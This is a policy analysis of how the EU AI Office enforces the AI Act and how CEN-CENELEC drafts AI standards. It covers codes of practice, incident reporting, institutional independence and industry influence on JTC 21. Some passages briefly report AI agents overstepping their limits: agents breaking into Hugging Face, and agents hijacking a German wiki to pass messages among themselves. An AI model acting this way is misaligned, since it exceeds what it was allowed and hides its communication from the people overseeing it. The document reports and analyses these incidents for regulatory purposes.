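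Signing the code is voluntary, but according to Lawfare, the Commission has said it will trust signatories more and that other companies can expect more requests for information. The Commission also takes a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. The code saves the Office work, because it can check signatories against one shared text instead of assessing a different method for each. The drawback is that a company that signs and then writes weak risk assessments may get less attention than one that refused to sign.

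Independent experts chaired the groups that drafted the code between autumn 2024 and July 2025. About a thousand people took part, including researchers, campaigners and representatives of authors and artists, mostly by commenting on drafts. The companies that make the models also had separate workshops with the chairs. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the companies privileged access and helped them weaken the code.

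The extra meetings had a practical purpose, since the companies knew which tests were feasible and could refuse to sign. But the drafters heard about the burdens of each rule mostly from those who would bear them, as the Federal Radio Commission did at its hearings in 1927. Critics would have to trace a harmful change in the text to a company request to show capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the industry did not get everything it wanted.

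### The first requests

The Office used its new powers for the first time on 24 August. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Office had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. She did not name the companies, but said the Office had not written to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

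The Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. This was a good use of a small staff, because anyone can check whether a company has published a summary. Judging whether a company's defences would stop a skilled thief takes much more expertise, so the answers to the security questions will be useful only if the Office has people who can evaluate them.

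Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The requests ended that period but were still a mild step. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine.

At a summit in Dublin in October, Virkkunen said the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic and concerned the companies' hacking incidents that summer. The companies had reportedly volunteered documents that the Office found insufficient. These may not have been new requests, because Virkkunen had listed the same subjects in August. The Office has not announced a compulsory evaluation, an order to change a model or a fine.

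### What the Office knew about Hugging Face

The Commission apparently knew about the Hugging Face break-in before it became public, contrary to the criticism that the EU learned of it from a company blog post. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them privately about their incidents before the news became public. Benifei and his colleagues in Parliament may well have learned of the break-in from the blog post.

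The Commission still depended on what OpenAI chose to tell it. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that almost everything known about the break-in came from the company responsible for it. Hugging Face had at least detected the break-in independently.

A later and more worrying case began in the spring of 2026, when OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki. They wrote about 18,000 posts there over two months, passing messages to one another. Outside researchers, not the AI Office, discovered this. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September and sent the Commission an incident report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not say when the report arrived. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", so the date would help show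 whether OpenAI complied.

The code of practice gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to people, property or the environment. An incident in which agents hijack a website without causing measurable harm may not clearly fit either category. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, though the Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. The law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

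Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covered the Hugging Face break-in. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks this exemption probably meant that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in. Herbosch (2026), a member of the scientific panel, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report it, but that future incidents may fall outside the reporting rule.

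The facts support both readings. One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, but OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released. In September lawmakers and legal experts were debating whether to update the Act to deal with such cases, according to MLex (2026). If Küsters is right, the Office's powers are weakest before a model's release, when finding a flaw would be most useful, and more staff would not fix that.

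### A department with political weight

The AI Office is legally part of the European Commission, not a separate agency. Under the Act, any reference to the Office means the Commission (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 92*). The Office therefore lacks the legal independence that data protection authorities have. Its staff work under a commissioner whose job includes making Europe less dependent on foreign technology.

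The EU's treaties require the Commission to act independently of national governments and companies. This protects the Office from national ministers, but not from the Commission's own priorities. Petropoulos and Reddel questioned in 2024 whether one office should both promote innovation and regulate it. For example, if the French developer Mistral broke the safety rules, the Office would have to act against a company that many European politicians want to succeed and whose success would help the Office meet its other goals.

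Trade is another source of pressure. After the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". CFG's *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) had already described trade negotiations as one of the forces reshaping the EU's enforcement priorities. An independent agency could in principle ignore such threats, but the Commission also negotiates trade agreements, so it has to consider what a fine on an American AI company might cost European exporters.

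There is nevertheless a good argument for keeping the Office inside the Commission. A company can't easily dismiss an institution that can remove its products from the whole EU market and has decades of experience in competition cases against large firms. The Commission also enforces the rules directly, which avoids the GDPR's heavy reliance on Ireland. Lawfare points to the EU's rules for large online platforms. The Commission opened a formal case against X within months of those rules taking effect, although none of the early cases produced a fine in the first year.

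This political weight should help most when a company resists, as Anthropic seemed to over Mythos. It helps less when the obstacle is the American government, and it can't replace staff who understand the models. It also makes inaction harder to challenge. Unlike Ireland's DPC, the AI Office has no group of peer regulators that can overrule it, and the Court of Justice can raise a fine only after the Commission has imposed one.

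Companies might have found it easier to ignore a separate agency with 72 enforcement staff and no powerful parent body, so the present arrangement is probably better for the first few cases. But the Commission could reduce the political risk, without losing influence over companies, by promising to publish the scientific panel's alerts, with dangerous details removed, and to explain any decision not to act on one. Outsiders could then see when it had set aside a technical warning.

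## Standards bodies and the writing of AI standards

The AI Act sets goals for the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but leaves most of the technical detail to private standards bodies. For example, makers must use suitable training data and reduce risks to an acceptable level, but the Act gives no test for either. (General-purpose models have the code of practice instead.)

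Like a small technical agency, a standards body has few permanent staff, and a new law can suddenly make its work pivotal. But nearly everyone who writes its rules works for someone else, often a company that will have to follow them.

### Volunteers and consensus

CEN and CENELEC are private associations whose members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. Its secretariat organises meetings and circulates documents. Volunteers write the standards, and their employers usually pay for their time and travel.

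A company that wants to take part joins a national body, usually for a fee. It can then send someone to the national committee that decides how the country will vote, and that committee can nominate experts for the European working groups. In a working group, experts speak for themselves and their employers rather than their country.

Working groups decide by consensus, which means that no important interest still firmly opposes the text on a substantial point, even if support is not unanimous. The convenor, who runs the group, judges when it has reached consensus, which makes the post influential.

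### How a private text gains legal force

A private standard becomes a harmonised standard in six steps:

1. The European Commission sends a request that lists the subjects and sets a deadline. The standards bodies may refuse it.
2. A working group writes a draft. Commission officials can attend and explain the law, but they don't write the text or vote.
3. The draft goes to public enquiry. Anyone can comment through a national body, and the national bodies vote.
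4. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the revised text. They can skip this step if the enquiry vote was positive.
5. The Commission checks whether the standard meets the request and the law.
6. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Once the standard is cited, authorities must presume that a product which follows it complies with the parts of the law the standard covers. Companies may ignore the standard, but they must then prove compliance another way. Most makers of high-risk AI systems can also assess their own products without an outside checker, so much depends on how demanding the standard is.

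The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016, in a case about building materials, that harmonised standards are part of EU law. It also expected the European Commission to monitor their drafting closely. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials follow JTC 21, including five from the AI Office's regulation and compliance unit.

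For some earlier standards, the Commission hired the consultancy EY to check drafts. EY has people on JTC 21 and has AI companies as clients, so the Commission decided to assess the AI standards itself. This avoids EY's conflict of interest but puts more work on the same small unit. It also means officials who advised the drafters may help to judge the result.

### JTC 21's missed deadlines

The Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. It wanted them on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The deadline was April 2025, according to a paper from the Council of the EU.

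In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. That June, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, only ten weeks away, though the Council paper gives the deadline as August 2026. JTC 21 missed both dates for most of the work.

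In October 2025 the two bodies took what they called exceptional measures to finish by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would complete six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well at enquiry, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would address any comments in the next version of the standard.

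The second measure saves time but gives outsiders less influence. People who are not on the committee usually first see a draft at enquiry. If JTC 21 saves their comments for a later version, those comments cannot change the first version to gain legal force.

EN 18286 was the first standard to be finished. It covers quality management, meaning a company's procedures for designing, checking and monitoring its AI systems. It went to enquiry on 30 October 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. Quality management is one of the ten subjects. The draft on risk management, arguably the most important, and the draft on logging (automatic record-keeping) went to enquiry only in May 2026.

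Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 under development. The first figure overstates the committee's progress because it includes background reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, which do not give companies a presumption of compliance with the Act.

### Why agreement takes so long

The economist Timothy Simcoe studied delays in setting standards in *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), using records from the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose volunteers write many of the internet's technical standards. As the internet became a large business between 1993 and 2003, the task force took longer and longer to agree.

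Simcoe's explanation starts with companies that have already invested in different designs. All of them would gain from a common standard, but each would gain more from a standard based on its own design. Under a consensus rule, a company that is losing the argument can hold out for a better offer. The more money depends on the choice, the longer it is worth holding out.

To test this, Simcoe used participants' email addresses to measure how many came from companies rather than universities. He also compared the task force's formal standards with documents it published only for information, which companies had much less reason to fight over. A larger commercial presence was associated with longer delays for the standards but not for the informational documents. This is fairly good evidence that commercial conflict caused some of the delay, because growing technical complexity or an overworked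 organisation should have slowed both.

The incentive to hold out may be stronger in JTC 21 than in internet standards bodies. Internet companies needed common standards so that their products would work together, but an AI company can sell its product without a standard on human oversight and might prefer to have none.

But JTC 21 also had ordinary reasons to be late. Its members began work on the request before the law was final, and few people had tried to standardise the subjects it covered. Nobody has separated the effects of these causes from those of commercial conflict in the way that Simcoe did.

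Work on quality management started more than a year late because members disagreed about an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). An expert on both the European and the international committee said the push to adopt it came from the United States and large technology companies.

### Postponing the high-risk duties

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028.

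Missing standards were a central reason for the change. Under the Commission's November 2025 proposal, the duties would have begun a set time after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, with the two later dates as a limit. Parliament and the national governments preferred fixed dates, which give companies more certainty.

The missing standards were one of several reasons for the delay. Many countries were late in choosing the authorities that would enforce the rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had publicly asked for a two-year pause. The missing standards made a strong case for some delay, but the Act never made its duties conditional on them, so the EU could have kept the original date and published guidance in the meantime instead of giving companies more time.

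If late standards delay the law, a company that dislikes the law has an incentive to prolong the drafting. Some people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected large technology companies of doing this, but they offered no proof. Prolonging the drafting would have been risky before 2025, because a company that delayed the standards might have faced the duties without an easy way to show compliance. It looks safer now that the EU has postponed the duties once. Fixed dates reduce the incentive only if companies believe the EU won't postpone the duties again.

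The new timetable is still tight. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, a catalogue entry for the logging standard, forecasts publication on 30 May 2027. The Commission took three months to assess and cite EN 18286. If the logging standard takes as long, companies would have about three months to adapt before the duties begin. The forecast may be too pessimistic, because the same catalogue once forecast EN 18286 for January 2027 and it came out six months early.

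### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21. It added people named in others' posts and a few from conference biographies and similar pages, for a total of 143.

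| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the committee. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but most of those firms had only one person on the committee. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on it.

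The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved, so the count missed at least a quarter of them. Consultants are also probably more likely than civil servants to mention the committee online, because they find clients partly by advertising their expertise. The group saw no reason to expect such a bias.

JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness surveyed the members in March 2025 and got a different result. According to the Commission, the survey found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The full results are on a platform that outsiders cannot access.

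The two findings may not conflict, because the survey may have counted self-employed consultants as independents rather than as business. In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, 62% were not company employees. Whether business has a majority therefore depends largely on whom the consultants represent, and they do not have to say publicly who pays them.

A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. An official active in one national AI committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the text. Large companies can afford to have their staff among those five. Kris Shrishak, who took part in standard-setting for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, said drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company can submit its internal policy, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the cheaper it will be for the company to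 follow. A company that supplies the first draft may also not need to overwhelm officials with comments, as the companies Wagner described did.

Multinationals also have more ways into the process, because a company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. One expert recalled an apparent consensus among people from seven countries who turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, including Ireland's.

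### What limits any one company

The Commission defends a large role for industry. Turning a legal duty into a technical requirement takes knowledge of how companies build AI systems, and most people with that knowledge work in industry. Companies are also the main users of the standards, and a standard they can't follow would protect nobody. The Commission argues that if JTC 21 adopted the conflict-of-interest rules that the Commission applies to its own expert groups, every AI provider would have to leave.

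The procedure limits the influence of individual companies. The head of a delegation has to present the position agreed by the national committee, regardless of who employs them. Only national bodies vote on the final text, so a company has to persuade many of them. Companies also have different interests. A representative of small firms runs the working group responsible for risk management and quality management, and small firms have little interest in rules that only a multinational can afford to follow.

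The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is the best test of these limits. That standard treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights. An expert on both committees said the international definition would have let companies weigh human rights against profit. JTC 21 agreed to review the international text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 did not meet the Act's requirements.

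By Carpenter and Moss's test, this looks like an attempt to shift policy that mostly failed. The Act itself defined the public interest, the committee and the Commission both defended it, and the need for consensus made it hard for the large companies to win. But consensus also made it easy for them to slow everyone down, and their opponents had to spend more than a year on the dispute. The European standard also had the same editor as the international one, a Microsoft employee.

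### Who gains from private rules

The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli examined the same question across many industries in *The New Global Rulers* (2011). They argue that international standards have winners and losers even when everyone describes the work as technical. A company whose existing practice becomes the standard can carry on as before, while its rivals pay to change.

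One survey compared American and European companies' experience with international product standards. European companies tended to report more influence. Each European country has one main standards body, which tells companies about proposals early and speaks for the whole country. The American system is split among hundreds of competing organisations, so American companies often learned of a proposal too late to change it. These findings rest on companies' own accounts of their influence, but the emphasis on early involvement fits Shrishak's remark about empty pages.

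In AI, the largest American companies seem to have overcome this disadvantage by joining European national bodies through their local offices. They also take part in the international committee, where many of the texts begin.

### The international committee and NIST

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the international committee on AI standards. Like JTC 21, it relies on volunteers appointed by national bodies. When Corporate Europe Observatory wrote its report, a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing closely resembled international ones. Six of seven international standards with a named editor had an editor from a company.

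European bodies often adopt international standards, which saves work and helps companies that sell in many countries. But a group that joins the debate only in Europe may arrive after international committees have made the main choices. The consumer and trade union groups that have a formal role in European standards have no automatic right to join SC 42, and taking part in both SC 42 and the European committee would double their costs.

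NIST, CAISI's parent agency, works differently because its own staff write the guidance. In 2020 Congress asked it for a voluntary framework to help organisations manage AI risks. NIST published two drafts, held workshops and received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations. It released the final version in January 2023, after about 18 months of work.

| | JTC 21 | SC 42 | NIST |
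|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | Mostly volunteers with other employers | Mostly volunteers with other employers | NIST staff |
| Who approves it | European national bodies | National bodies worldwide | NIST |
| What readers pay | Usually a fee | Usually a fee | Nothing |
| Legal effect | Presumption of compliance, once cited | None on its own | None on its own |

NIST's speed is weak evidence that public employees write standards faster. Its framework is general and companies can ignore it, so they had less reason to fight over the wording. They may have more reason now, since a Texas law gives some protection in court to companies that follow NIST's guidance or a similar framework.

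Having staff draft the framework also leaves NIST more exposed to political control than JTC 21, which no single government could order to change its standards. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

In 2025 NIST began testing a combination of the two methods. Its staff collect ideas from the public, write an early draft, and hand it to a private standards body. This would address the empty-page problem, because a public office would write the text that everyone else has to argue against. It would also cost much less than writing whole standards.

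### Testing the remedies

EU law already gives small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions the right to take part in European standard-setting. The Commission gives the four organisations that represent them a total of about €4.2 million a year, which has to cover every subject from toys to lifts. The trade unions' share is only €366,000.

The money has had some effect. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups and contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, and the trade unions lead the task group on inclusiveness. But none of the four can vote. One person from a non-profit said it took nine months to get access to the documents. These groups have information and a seat, but not the real power that Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted outside groups to have.

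Since so few people write the text, the EU would probably gain more by paying several academics and civil society experts to draft full-time than by paying dozens to attend meetings. The payments should come from a public fund and last for years, so the experts have time to learn the procedures and don't depend on consulting for the companies.

Standards bodies usually sell the standards they publish. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest justified giving two non-profit groups access to harmonised standards (Euronews, 2024). The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards once it has cited them.

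Free access to standards used in law is right in principle, because people should be able to read the law without paying for it. It also helps researchers and small firms check whether a standard is too weak. But it comes only after the important decisions have been made, and it threatens the sales income that pays for the secretariats. If governments don't replace that income, standards bodies may depend more on members' fees, which large companies can most easily afford.

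Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that the public could not see JTC 21's minutes or its members' affiliations. The Commission replied that it did not have this information either. The platform it can use shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them, so the Commission cannot easily check whether the committee is balanced. Its request does, however, require CEN and CENELEC to report on how they ensured balance.

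The Commission also argued that a draft is not yet law and that publishing working documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration, but two days later the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness.

Publishing every working document could lead companies to share less about their own failures and make it harder for members to change their minds. Neither objection applies to a list of names, employers and consultants' clients. Such a list would take little effort, exclude nobody and settle most of the argument over the 143 people on LinkedIn. It would also show where several national experts worked for the same company. The case for publishing drafts before the enquiry is strongest when JTC 21 plans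 to defer comments to the next version.

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate standards. A company that follows these specifications gets the same presumption of compliance. The Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to write any, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved deficient.

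This power could be useful even if the Commission never uses it, because companies would have less to gain from holding out in a committee if they expected officials to write the rules instead. Similarly, the DPC may propose tougher fines because other authorities can overrule it. But the threat works only if companies believe it. The AI Office needed help from other units just to review JTC 21's drafts, and writing replacements would take far more expertise. The Commission could make the threat more believable by preparing a specification on one overdue subject, such as risk management, and publishing it if the standard is not ready by a fixed date in 2027.
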